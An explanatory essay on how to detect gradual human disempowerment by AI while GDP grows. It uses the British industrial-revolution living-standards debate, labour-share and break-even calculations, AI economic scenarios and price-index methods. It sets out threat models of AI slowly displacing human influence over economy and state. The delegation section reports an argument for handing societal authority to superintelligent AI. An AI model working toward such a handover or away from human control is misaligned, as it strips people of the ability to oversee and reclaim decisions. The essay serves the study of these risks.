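# Which indicators would reveal gradual human disempowerment while GDP rises

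## Why rising GDP can hide a loss, and why historians' disputes help

Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, is the usual measure of how an economy is doing. Over long periods it has risen together with ordinary people's living standards, but the two could stop rising together. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation, without a sudden takeover. It could go on for years while GDP rises. A billion dollars' worth of new data centres adds as much to GDP as a billion dollars' worth of new houses, regardless of who owns them or who decided to build them.

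Detecting such a loss requires indicators other than GDP. Economic historians have long faced a similar problem. British output grew between about 1770 and 1850, and people have argued for two hundred years over whether British workers gained from it. They disagree largely because they chose different things to measure, and most of the same choices arise when assessing whether AI is disempowering people.

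### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people act deliberately. They vote, go on strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. These systems also depend on people. A firm that needs workers has to pay them, and the workers spend their pay on things they want, which gives other firms a reason to make those things. People do most of the producing and buying. By the figures the paper cites, labour has received around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

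Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need made states more responsive to their citizens. States that wanted skilled workers and willing armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. The closest thing to a test of this idea is the "rentier state", a country whose government lives mainly on oil revenue or similar income. Such governments tax their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. The test is only partial because even an oil-funded dictatorship needs human police, who can refuse orders.

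AI might weaken the dependence in a way that earlier machines did not. A loom or a calculator took over one task, and people moved on to others. A system that can do nearly all cognitive work could also do the jobs that people would have moved into. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions would then lose ground to competitors that do not, and states would face the same pressure from rival states. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does what its owner asked.

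People also cannot simply rely on one institution to repair another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. Living standards hold up, but the government gains leverage over its citizens because they now depend on its payments and it no longer depends on their taxes. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI can spend some of those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

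This argument is a chain of conditional steps, and it depends most on the claim that AI will replace people nearly everywhere, leaving no large field of work where they remain necessary. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to gradual scenarios as a group and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI. The idea has spread anyway, reaching a general audience in October through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). Good indicators are as useful to sceptics as to believers, because a long run of readings showing people still in demand and still in charge would count against the argument.

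Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In one, *relative disempowerment*, people keep or gain wealth in absolute terms but lose their share of influence. For example, everyone in a country might live comfortably on a state payment, with medicine improving every year and little crime. Most new investment would go into computing facilities whose output no human uses. Elections would still take place, but the winners would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and no voter could follow the reasoning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes much the same condition, in which people stay "numerous and materially prosperous" without meaningful influence. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have also lost the realistic means of getting their influence back.

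*Absolute disempowerment* means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich as measured by GDP. For example, a family might be unable to pay for rent and heating in a year of record GDP because AI-run businesses have outbid households for land and energy. The same family might have endless entertainment at almost no cost, since only machine thinking has become cheap.

Household budgets and health records would eventually show the second picture, but they would not show the first at all. Wages may also be misleading at first. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model of automation in which wages climb for a while and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. In that model, a decade of rising pay does not rule out a later collapse.

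### The basic measures

A *money wage* is the sum a worker receives, such as £500 a week. A *real wage* is what that sum will buy. If pay rises from £500 to £550 and prices also rise by 10%, the real wage has not changed.

A *price index* measures how much prices have risen overall by averaging the price changes of different items, each weighted by its share of spending. *The Standard of Living debate and Britain's industrial revolution* (Koot, 2012) recounts how the economic historian Charles Feinstein built one for British workers from the prices of twelve foods, beer, coal, candles, clothing, footwear and rent. The weights matter a good deal. If food goes up by 20% while rent stays the same, the index rises by 10% for a household that spends half its money on each, and the worker whose pay went from £500 to £550 has broken even. For a household that spends three-quarters of its money on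 food and the rest on rent, the index rises by 15%, and the same pay rise leaves it about 4% poorer.

The *labour share* is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. If workers receive $60 billion in pay and benefits out of a national income of $100 billion, the labour share is 60%. The official American figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 52.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts a series for businesses outside farming that peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and had dropped to 53.7% by the start of 2026. The steady 60% in Kulveit and colleagues is labour's share of the whole of GDP, which is a different measure, so it does not necessarily conflict with that decline.

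The record low in American workers' share of income may not be due to AI. Most of the fall since 1960 happened before capable language models existed, and the economist Gregory Daco thinks that the recent gains in American productivity also predate AI's effects (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). A falling labour share can therefore be a real warning about workers' position but poor evidence of what caused the fall.

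*Anthropometric evidence* uses measurements of people's bodies, especially adult height, to assess living standards. If army recruits born in the 1840s were shorter than those born in the 1820s, the later group probably ate worse or fell ill more often as children, even if wage records for those years look good.

### Two centuries of argument about British workers

The most famous charge against early industry came from Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, in *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). Before the machines, weavers had worked at home, with a little land to farm and hours of their own choosing, and Engels claimed that "their material position was far better than that of their successors". Machinery had multiplied the nation's wealth, he wrote, while workers lost their property and job security. The weavers he described gained at first. The spinning jenny, invented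 in the 1760s, let one person spin many threads at once, and yarn became so plentiful that employers wanted more weavers and paid them more. Many gave up farming to weave full time. By about 1804 the power loom could compete with them, and those who had given up farming had no land to go back to. Anyone who tracked only weavers' pay during the good years would have recorded a gain while the weavers were giving up their independence.

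Engels was writing polemic, and he did not base his portrait of contented cottage weavers on a wage series. The question of whether he was right about workers in general became the *standard-of-living debate*, which Floud, in *A Tall Story?*, calls the "longest-running controversy in British economic history". Optimists hold that British workers gained between about 1770 and 1850, while pessimists hold that they gained little or lost. The poet Robert Southey and the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay had argued over it before Engels wrote. In the 1920s J. H. Clapham took the optimists' side and J. L. Hammond the pessimists'. T. S. Ashton reopened the debate in 1949 by finding that real wages rose after 1820.

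By then the Cold War had begun, and the debate over the history of British capitalism had become a debate about capitalism itself. The Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm replied to Ashton that high unemployment made the wage figures inconclusive. He also pointed out that the number of cattle and sheep slaughtered at various markets had not kept up with population. Max Hartwell, an optimist, answered that new markets kept opening, so counts from the old ones no longer measured how much meat people ate. He also pointed to goods that workers could not have bought before, such as cheap cotton clothes and popular magazines. Clark Nardinelli describes this exchange in Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*.

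Later work used far better data and narrowed the disagreement between the two camps without ending it. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson found that manual workers' real wages had doubled in about thirty years after 1819. Feinstein, using a different price index, found a much slower rise. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, agreed with Feinstein and thought Engels was largely right about the decades when output per worker rose but real wages barely did. Gregory Clark has argued that workers did better than either Engels or Feinstein thought. According to Nardinelli's updated account for Econlib, the remaining dispute is about when living standards rose. Most optimists say they were rising by the 1810s or 1820s, or earlier, while pessimists see no marked improvement until the 1840s or 1850s. If the pessimists are right, a worker born in 1790 could have died before seeing much improvement.

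Politics partly explains why the dispute was so heated, and thin records partly explain why it lasted so long, but most of the disagreement came from choices of measurement. Nardinelli's arithmetic shows that the choice of dates alone can reverse the conclusion. Between 1760 and 1860, British real income per person doubled, while the share going to the poorest 65% of the population fell from about 29% to 25%. Their average real income therefore rose by more than 70%, which supports the optimists. From 1790 to 1840, however, income per person grew by only about 0.3% a year, or 16% over the half-century. If the poorer group's share had fallen to 86% of its starting level in that time, their average income would not have risen at all (1.16 × 0.86 is almost exactly 1). Most economic historians agree that incomes became more unequal in those years, though they differ on how much.

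Other choices had similar effects on historians' conclusions. They had to decide which prices to use, whether to count people without regular wages, and how much extra pay would make up for life in a filthy town. They also had to decide what to compare the record with. Britain spent much of the period at war, with bad harvests and a fast-growing population, so workers might have been poorer still without the new machines. How workers fared is therefore a different question from what industry did to them, and the same wage series can lead to different correct answers to each.

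### Where the British comparison stops

Allen puts labour's share of British national income at about 60% in the late eighteenth century, about half by the middle of the nineteenth, and back at its old level by around 1900. Throughout this period, mills, mines and railways could not run without workers, who shared in the growth once wages began to keep pace with output. In the scenario that worries Kulveit and colleagues, industry no longer needs workers. The British recovery is therefore weak grounds for expecting another one, and the history is much more useful for learning how to measure welfare, meaning how well people live.

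The historians' debate offers less on influence, meaning people's ability to change what firms, states and other institutions do, because it is mostly about consumption. Floud calls economic growth merely a means to more consumption, which is a sensible premise for a study of living standards but leaves out who was in charge. Engels did notice that comfort and influence can diverge. In his account, cottage weavers were comfortable, but they deferred to the local squire and "never talked politics". Industry made their successors poorer and drove them to demand a say. He describes relative disempowerment in reverse, since living standards fell while political ambition rose, and a real-wage index would capture only the change in living standards.

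Landowners in this period are a closer parallel to the modern worry. Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's argument that the English landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite a strong starting position, a warning to anyone who expects that owning assets will protect people from AI. Allen's figures fit the economic side of that story. The real rent of land rose slowly from 1760 to the late nineteenth century, while rent's share of national income declined. Landowners could therefore collect more each decade and still matter less to the economy. To establish whether they also lost their hold on government, historians have to look beyond rent figures to who sat in Parliament and whose interests won when it voted.

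## Deciding in advance what would count as a loss

During industrialization, English landowners' rent rose in pounds but fell as a share of national income, so whether they gained or lost depends on the measure. People who see both results before deciding which measure matters will tend to pick the one that suits them.

Medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial before they enrol any patients, which guards against choosing it to suit the results. People who monitor disempowerment can likewise write down what they will measure, what they will compare it with and whose situation it describes before they look at the data. A fixed test can become outdated. According to Hartwell, this happened to counts of cattle at the old British markets once new markets opened. The monitors should then publish their reason for changing the test and recalculate the earlier figures, so that readers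 can see whether the change altered the result.

### The choices to make

A test can measure welfare or influence, and people who argue about disempowerment often switch between the two. In an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the writer Matthew Barnett objected that the word "disempowerment" was too vague. It could describe a world in which people receive less than 1% of all income but still live very well, or something much worse. The objection is fair, and recording welfare and influence separately would address it.

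A test can use a level, such as a household's income after inflation, or a share of a total, such as labour's share of national income. When the total grows quickly, a level can rise while the matching share falls.

The result must then be compared with either the past or the path the economy would have followed without AI. Suppose a worker's income would have grown by 2% a year without AI, or 22% over ten years, but with AI it rises by only 10%. She is better off than she was and about 10% worse off than she would have been. The past is on record, while the path without AI comes from a model, and modellers disagree. But only a comparison with the path without AI can show what AI did. Historians likewise have to separate hardship caused by factories from hardship caused by war and bad harvests.

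Finally, the test can apply to everyone together or to the people doing worst. A country's total income can rise while a third of its people grow poorer. The problem is more severe for influence, because humans as a group could remain firmly in charge of AI while nearly all of them lost their say to a few hundred owners and officials.

### Four outcomes that GDP cannot tell apart

Recording welfare and influence separately gives four combinations, and GDP could be rising in every one of them.

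| | Influence rises | Influence falls |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare rises | Pay buys more each year. Votes, strikes and boycotts change what ministers and employers do more often than they used to. | Relative disempowerment. Incomes, medicine and safety improve, but firms and ministries follow AI advice that no voter or shareholder can effectively challenge. |
| Welfare falls | Rent and food prices outrun pay, while new unions, parties or legal rights give people more say. Engels's account of early factory workers fits here. | Absolute disempowerment, once people struggle to meet basic needs. AI-run businesses outbid households for land and energy, and protest no longer moves anyone who could help. |

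Indicators that covered only welfare would show a loss for Engels's factory workers but not for a comfortable population that had lost its influence. In some ways, though, the comfortable population faces the greater long-run danger. People who are poor but gaining influence have some means of improving their situation, while the comfortable population depends on whoever now makes the decisions and may have no way to regain its comfort if it later disappears.

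### How a smaller share can be a larger income

The choice between level and share matters most for pay, because many forecasts of advanced AI combine fast growth with a falling labour share. The economist Alex Tabarrok worked out when workers would lose money in such a world. As Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, puts it, what counts is a product:

labour income = GDP × labour share

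If GDP grows faster with AI than it would have without it, the labour share can fall some way before labour income drops below its path without AI. The lowest share that leaves workers no worse off is the break-even share:

break-even share = starting share × [(1 + growth without AI) ÷ (1 + growth with AI)]ᵗ

where t is the number of years. Tabarrok starts with a labour share of 60% and growth of 2% a year in GDP per person. If AI raises growth to 5%, GDP after ten years is about 34% larger than it would otherwise have been, and the break-even share is 60% × (1.02 ÷ 1.05)¹⁰, or about 45%. If AI raises growth to 10%, GDP more than doubles relative to the path without AI, and the share can fall to about 28%. If AI does not raise growth at all, the break-even share stays at 60% and every point that labour loses is a real loss of income.

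Tabarrok applied the calculation to three stylised views of AI. The table adds the break-even share for each. Apart from rounding, the transfer is the difference between the break-even share and the actual share.

| View | Growth a year | Labour share after ten years | Break-even share | Transfer needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI displaces few tasks and adds little growth | 2.1% | 56.6% | 59.4% | 2.7% of GDP |
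| AI also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | 48.9% | None |
| AI displaces three-quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% of GDP |

On the first view, workers lose income although the labour share falls by only 3.4 points. Their income rises on the second view, even though the share falls by 8.6 points. Someone who watched only the labour share would wrongly conclude that workers do worse on the second view.

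Tabarrok considers even the 5.3% manageable. He notes that federal payroll taxes alone come to about 6% of GDP, so the government could cut them and instead tax consumption, which people who live on capital income would also pay. But payroll taxes are levied on pay, so if the labour share fell to 22.9%, the same rates would raise only about 2.3% of GDP. Abolishing them would then give workers back less than half of what they had lost. The rest would have to come from other tax cuts or direct payments.

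ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, ran a similar break-even calculation to find how far the labour share would have to fall before tax revenue fell too. It considers a lasting collapse in labour income unlikely because it expects displaced workers to move into new occupations.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Tabarrok chose his growth rates and labour shares to represent different views of AI, including his own. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, derived theirs from a single model of the American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude, published the paper in September.

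The model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks, each done either by workers or by capital, which here includes software and computing power. About 62% of workers are in "cognitive" occupations such as management, sales and office work, and AI affects only their tasks. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it for them and how much it cuts the cost of those tasks. The scenarios also differ in how often AI replaces workers instead of assisting them, how many new tasks for people appear, and how long workers who lose cognitive jobs take to find other work.

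When AI takes over a task, everything that employers used to pay workers for it goes to the owners of capital, even if the AI is only slightly cheaper. The economy gets richer by the amount saved, and who gets that gain depends on how fast the economy can add capital. If firms can build data centres quickly, competition holds down the return on them and most of the gain goes to wages. If computing power stays scarce, its owners keep more of the gain.

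Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their three scenarios. In the table, the break-even share is 60% divided by the growth in GDP relative to the path without AI.

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the economy done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of those done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
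| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Break-even share | 59.1% | 55.4% | 45.3% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole receive about what they would have received without AI, and nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Multiplying GDP by the labour share puts labour income about 0.3% below its path without AI, while the paper's own figure, which adds up the pay of the two groups of workers, is 0.5% above that path.

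Whether this scenario counts as a loss depends on the indicator chosen. Total labour income is about 13% higher than in 2024 and no lower than it would have been without AI, so a monitor who had chosen income as the criterion would report no loss. A monitor who had chosen the labour share would report a fall of nearly 15 percentage points in a few years. According to the paper, the American labour share fell by only slightly more than four points in the four decades after 1980. A monitor who looked only at cognitive workers would find their total pay 31% lower than it would have been without AI.

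Economists have already drawn different lessons from these results, though neither side disputes the table. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, welcomed them as support for his argument. He extended the scenarios to ten years and found that only the modest one required a net transfer to workers. Korinek and colleagues agree that the extreme scenario produces enough wealth to compensate the losers, but they stress that this compensation would not happen through growth alone. They add that transfers on the necessary scale have no precedent as a response to new technology. Tabarrok thinks this is too pessimistic, partly because young people would choose different careers and older workers would retire.

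The reassuring figure for labour income also depends heavily on an assumption that Korinek and colleagues acknowledge is unmeasured. In the main version of the model, the supply of capital grows by 3% when the price owners can charge for its use rises by 1%. When they reran the extreme scenario with a response of only 1%, GDP was still 21.3% above its path without AI, but the average wage was 9.2% below its path without AI instead of 9.7% above it.

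They also describe a case in which AI spreads as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as readily as in the extreme one, while capital is slow to expand. GDP ends up 7.2% higher than it would without AI, but labour income ends up about 7% lower, a loss equal to 4.3% of GDP without AI. Workers are poorer in this case than in the main extreme scenario, even though labour's share of GDP is higher (roughly 52%, compared with 45.2%).

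Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out another weakness. The model calculates GDP from the supply side alone and leaves out whether people can afford to buy what the economy produces. If unemployed office workers cut their spending, other businesses would lose customers and might lay off staff too. In the extreme scenario, where 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed, this drop in spending could push labour income below the break-even line.

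### Whether influence follows income or share

Tabarrok makes a strong case for watching income if the concern is living standards. A family pays its rent with dollars, and a smaller share of a much larger economy can be more dollars. He adds that under many scenarios people could work half as many hours at a higher hourly wage than they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital would still gain.

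Barnett applies this reasoning to power too. In a January 2025 reply to Kulveit and colleagues, he pointed out that the British aristocracy lost relative power during industrialization and that few people think this was bad. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, and most other people eventually lived better. In an interview posted by Wilbin, David Duvenaud, one of those colleagues, treats the same aristocrats as a warning, as does Beren Millidge. Both readings can be right, because Barnett's is about welfare and everyone else's gains, while Duvenaud's is about whether a group that starts out in charge can stay there.

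The argument for watching shares is that influence is often competitive. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives legal services, marketing and political persuasion as examples of goods whose value depends on how much one side buys compared with the other. Suppose workers and owners of capital each spend 1% of their income on political campaigns. Without AI, workers outspend owners by 50%. In the extreme scenario, workers spend the same amount as before, but owners outspend them by about 21%. The essay argues that wages could well rise while the labour share heads towards zero, and that the main reason to care about the share is how its fall would affect the concentration of influence over the future.

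Land and energy are similar, since people have to bid for them. If capital income rises by 81% while labour income stays flat, workers may be outbid for housing where they want to live. A falling labour share can then reduce welfare too, although the monitor will see this only by tracking the right prices.

Still, the labour share is an imperfect guide to influence. When it falls, income may move from people as workers to people as owners, with none going to AI systems, and many of those owners are also workers with pensions and savings. How reassuring this is depends on who owns the AI companies. Trammell observes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that much of the new wealth arises in private markets, which are open only to large investors, so an American with an ordinary workplace pension could not invest directly in a company such as xAI.

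Workers could keep their influence even if labour's share of GDP fell, because votes do not depend on income and a government could protect that influence by law. A steady labour share also does not prove that ordinary workers still matter. As Forethought notes, a few highly paid entertainers could hold the share up while everyone else's wages shrank as a fraction of GDP.

A sensible rule is therefore to judge welfare by levels and to treat a falling share as a reason to look for direct evidence that people are losing influence. Under this rule, the extreme scenario would count as no loss of income for workers as a whole, but whether people had lost influence would remain an open question. It cannot be answered with the model, which leaves out politics.

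### When delegation becomes loss

People may also give up decisions willingly. If a patient lets an AI system choose her treatment because it is right more often than her doctor, it seems odd to say that anything has been taken from her. Defining every decision made by AI as a loss would mean counting people as disempowered whenever they let AI decide because they found it useful.

In November 2026, AI companies argued in public over whether people should hand authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people, and think that in many cases it should. They reason that insisting on keeping people in charge would be foolish, and perhaps wrong, if AI proves better at curing diseases and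 averting disasters. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if statistics show that the cars are safer. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the related argument that AI which reliably serves human interests could increase people's effective control over events, and that refusing to hand decisions over might be a grave mistake.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, responded that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he wanted people to surrender their free will and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He accused the original report, which Axios stood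 by, of confusing AI governing society with AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also complained that rivals talk about human control without substantially changing what they build.

Amodei's distinction rules out the crudest objection to automation, but it isn't enough by itself to separate delegation from loss. Deciding one disability claim is a task, but if AI systems decide all of them, along with all tax audits, planning applications and parole requests, they are doing much of what a government does, even though nobody voted to let AI govern. But a parliament can hand a large power to an outside body and remain in charge, as long as it can take the power back.

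A better criterion is whether people can take a decision back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegation does not amount to disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, have something to replace the AI with, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. This suggests a working definition in which delegation becomes loss when the people who live under a decision can no longer reclaim it by any workable procedure without intolerable hardship.

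Suppose a benefits agency lets an AI system decide disability claims. In the first year, the minister can suspend the system and the old caseworkers can take over immediately. Five years later, the minister has the same legal power, but the caseworkers have left and no other supplier can run the system. Suspending it would leave claimants without money for months, so the agency has lost most of its ability to reverse its decision to use the system.

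The minister also needs to be able to tell a bad decision from a good one, or the legal right to overrule the system is of little use. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a future in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science.

Competition can also make a decision hard to reclaim. In its profile of the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours imagines company boards that overrule their AI systems, only for their share prices to collapse because the AI had the better strategy. A company that reclaims the decision alone may lose too much, but the loss might be bearable if a law required every competitor to do the same. A monitor therefore has to check whether a legislature could reclaim the decision before concluding that nobody can.

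A delegation of power can be slow to reverse without being irrevocable. Many countries deliberately make it hard to remove judges or overrule a central bank, because these institutions are meant to be protected from quick political control. Voters can still change them over time through new appointments or new laws. The same could be true of an AI system that no minister can switch off quickly, as long as a legislature can replace it within a few years and has an alternative available.

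A permanent handover that people want is a harder case. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that humanity will one day be happy to leave the future to AI systems it regards as worthy descendants. Under the definition above, this would still be a loss of influence, because later generations could not undo it. Some people would think the loss worthwhile. That is a moral judgment, and people who disagree about it can still use an indicator to agree on whether the loss has happened.

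Written rules may give officials the power to take decisions back from an AI system, but monitors can't tell whether that power is real until someone uses it. They can look for cases in which officials overruled the system and the service kept running. If there are none, a trial would help. A benefits agency, for example, could have its staff decide one week's claims each year without the AI and count how many they finish.

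## Choosing a price index for human living costs

Anyone who judges welfare by levels needs a price index, and the choice of index can change the result. Historians' estimates of British real wage growth over the same sixty years range from 12% to 46.5%, and much of that gap comes from differences in their price indices.

No single price index suits every purpose. The Economics Observatory, a British site where economists answer the public's questions, notes that a country like the UK might want separate indices for consumer prices, producer prices, imports and exports, and houses. The prices households pay are the relevant ones for measuring welfare. Dividing pay by a price index for everything the country produces instead compares pay with the value of output.

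### Fixed baskets and moving baskets

The simplest index prices the same shopping basket in two different years. A Laspeyres index uses the basket that people bought in the first year:

Laspeyres = Σ p₁q₀ ÷ Σ p₀q₀

Here p is the price of a good, q is the quantity bought, 0 and 1 stand for the first and second year, and Σ means adding up over all goods. A Paasche index uses the second year's basket instead:

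Paasche = Σ p₁q₁ ÷ Σ p₀q₁

The results differ because people buy more of whatever has become cheaper. A Laspeyres index ignores this and tends to overstate the rise in the cost of living, while a Paasche index tends to understate it. The Fisher index is a compromise between them:

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

The three indices usually give similar results, but AI could make them differ widely. Suppose a household buys 90 units of necessities and 10 units of AI services in the first year, all at $1 a unit. In the second year, necessities cost $1.30 a unit and AI services cost 10 cents. The household buys the same necessities and ten times as much AI, so its spending rises from $100 to $127.

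| Index | Calculation | Change in prices |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | (90 × 1.30 + 10 × 0.10) ÷ 100 | +18% |
| Paasche | 127 ÷ (90 + 100) | −33% |
| Fisher | √(1.18 × 0.668) | −11% |

The Paasche calculation values the second year's AI services at $100, their cost at first-year prices, although the household would probably never have bought so much at those prices. The Fisher index has the same problem to a lesser degree. It shows the cost of living falling by 11% in a year when a household with a fixed income of $100 could no longer afford the $117 its usual necessities now cost.

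A chained index compares each year only with the year before, using up-to-date quantities, and multiplies the results together:

Chained index = I₀₁ × I₁₂ × I₂₃ × …

Here I₀₁ is the index from year 0 to year 1, and so on. Chaining is usually an improvement, since a basket from 1990 contains no smartphones. But it also gives more influence to a good whose price keeps collapsing. If AI services make up 10% of a fixed basket, they can never lower the index by more than 10% in total, because their price can't fall below zero. With a chained index, they can lower it again every year. Suppose households always spend a tenth of their budget on AI, its price falls by 90% a year, and all other prices rise by 10% a year. A chained Laspeyres index would show no inflation (0.9 × 1.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 1), even though rent and food would cost a third more after three years.

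### Four estimates of the same sixty years

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, compares four estimates of British real wage growth between 1780 and 1840. Feinstein's is 12% and Allen's is 18%. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages*, support a figure of 35%, and Clark's estimate is 46.5%. The 12% figure has become well known in discussions of AI because Carl Benedikt Frey, who writes about automation, cited it as a warning. Frey took it from Allen's work, but Crafts points out that it was Feinstein's estimate.

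Allen used Feinstein's money wages and replaced only the price index, so the difference between their real wage estimates comes entirely from prices. Real wages rise by 18% with Allen's index and 12% with Feinstein's, so Allen's index must have ended the period about 5% lower.

Clark disagreed with Feinstein about both pay and prices. In Clark (2018), *Average Earnings and Retail Prices, UK, 1209-2017*, average earnings rise 94%, from £17.64 a year in the 1780s to £34.15 in the 1840s. Prices rise 30%, so real earnings rise 49%. This is slightly more than 46.5%, partly because it compares whole decades. Clark's money wages rose 9% more than Feinstein's between the 1770s and the 1860s. The two series diverged mainly between 1795 and 1815, a period for which they rely on very different evidence about farm wages. Feinstein worried about his own farm series for those years because it had no reliable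 benchmark between 1795 and 1824.

If the same 9% applies to the years from 1780 to 1840, Clark's price index must have ended about 17% lower than Feinstein's. Prices would then explain roughly two-thirds of the gap between their real-wage estimates, and money wages the other third. The split is rough because the 9% covers a longer period. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Clark's or Humphries and Weisdorf's wage data to Feinstein's.

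The 35% estimate differs from Allen's mostly because of pay. Humphries and Weisdorf collected 6,800 payments to men hired by the year, so they did not have to guess how many days a labourer worked. Many of these men also received food and lodging, which Humphries and Weisdorf valued at the cost of a basket that Allen had designed. When bread doubles in price, an index of shop prices would exaggerate the loss to a farm servant whose employer feeds him.

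### The items in dispute

Lindert and Williamson made the optimists' case in 1983 using a "best guess" price index that combined several earlier ones. According to Koot, this index rose by 72.5% from around 1790 to the last years of the Napoleonic Wars, then fell by 27.3% by the early 1820s and by another 26% by the late 1840s. It therefore ended about 7% below where it started, so nearly any rise in money wages over the whole period counts as a real gain.

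After the wars, Feinstein's index fell much more slowly than Lindert and Williamson's, dropping by 37% between 1810–14 and 1849–51 compared with 51% for theirs. A worker whose money wage never changed could buy 59% more at the end of those years by Feinstein's index and 104% more by Lindert and Williamson's. Koot attributes the difference to the weights, to new series for clothing and rent, and to items Feinstein added, including potatoes, milk, cheese, oatmeal and drink.

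Price records that Clark, an optimist, later compiled help to show why the additions mattered. The table compares averages for whole decades.

| Item | 1780s to 1840s | 1810s to 1840s |
|---|---|---|
| Potatoes | +75% | +19% |
| Cheese | +66% | −16% |
| Milk | +58% | −27% |
| Beer | +57% | −8% |
| Oatmeal | +49% | −24% |
| Beef | +44% | −28% |
| Bread | +22% | −38% |
| Tea | −42% | −41% |
| Coffee | −61% | −50% |

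After the 1810s, the prices of milk, cheese, oatmeal and beer fell less than the price of bread, and potatoes became more expensive. A price index that gives these foods more weight and bread less therefore shows a slower fall in the cost of living. Over the half-century, a family that lived on potatoes, cheese and beer fared much worse than one that could switch to tea and coffee.

Bread makes up about 22% of Clark's basket for 1790–1819 and about 15% after 1820. Clark estimated the price of bread of constant quality from the prices of wheat, labour, fuel, salt and candles instead of using the recorded price of a loaf. London regulated bread until 1815, and around 1790 a loaf sold for about 8% less than it cost to make. Clark doubted that bakers had been subsidising their customers for years, so he concluded that the loaves had contained less wheat.

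Allen objected that Clark had overstated wheat's share of the cost of bread by leaving out the baker's own return. Clark had relied on a 1767 breakdown of the navy's baking costs, in which wheat accounted for 92%. He replied that wheat still made up 81% in London's official figures for 1797–1813, which included profits. But bread cannot explain most of the gap. London's bread prices varied by nearly 20% relative to the price of wheat, and even if that whole difference fell between the two dates, it would change the index by only about 4%.

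Clark assembled 5,125 observations of rent and adjusted them for housing quality. Rents rose greatly relative to other prices as people moved to towns, and he raised the weight of lodging from 5% before 1820 to 11% afterwards. His treatment of rent makes the cost of living rise faster, so it works against his optimistic conclusion.

Factories made cotton cloth much cheaper, but workers also needed boots and coats. In Clark's index, finished suits make up almost half of spending on clothes from 1820 to 1855, while cotton cloth makes up about 7%, or less than 1% of the whole basket. An index that used cotton to stand for all clothing would greatly exaggerate how much workers saved on clothes.

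Clark wanted an index for everyone who earned an income from work, so he included the spending of the middle classes. After 1820 he gave a tenth of the weight to services, such as the work of servants, whom few farm labourers employed, and another 2% to books. Feinstein's basket covered manual workers. Clark's broader basket does not necessarily give a more optimistic result, because when servants' wages rise, so do the costs of the families that employ them. But his index describes a different group of people from the one at the centre of the standard-of-living debate.

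**The formula.** Clark also used a geometric index, which multiplies the price changes together after raising each to the power of its share in spending:

Geometric index = Π (p₁ ÷ p₀)ˢ

Here s is the share of spending and Π means multiplying over all goods. Using this formula means assuming that people spend the same share of their budget on a good however much its price changes. With the same prices and shares, this geometric index cannot rise by more than an arithmetic average such as the Laspeyres index. If the nine items in the table had equal weights, their prices would rise by 30% between the 1780s and 1840s on an arithmetic average and by 18% on a geometric one. Equal weights give coffee far too much influence, so the choice of average probably has a smaller effect on Clark's actual index.

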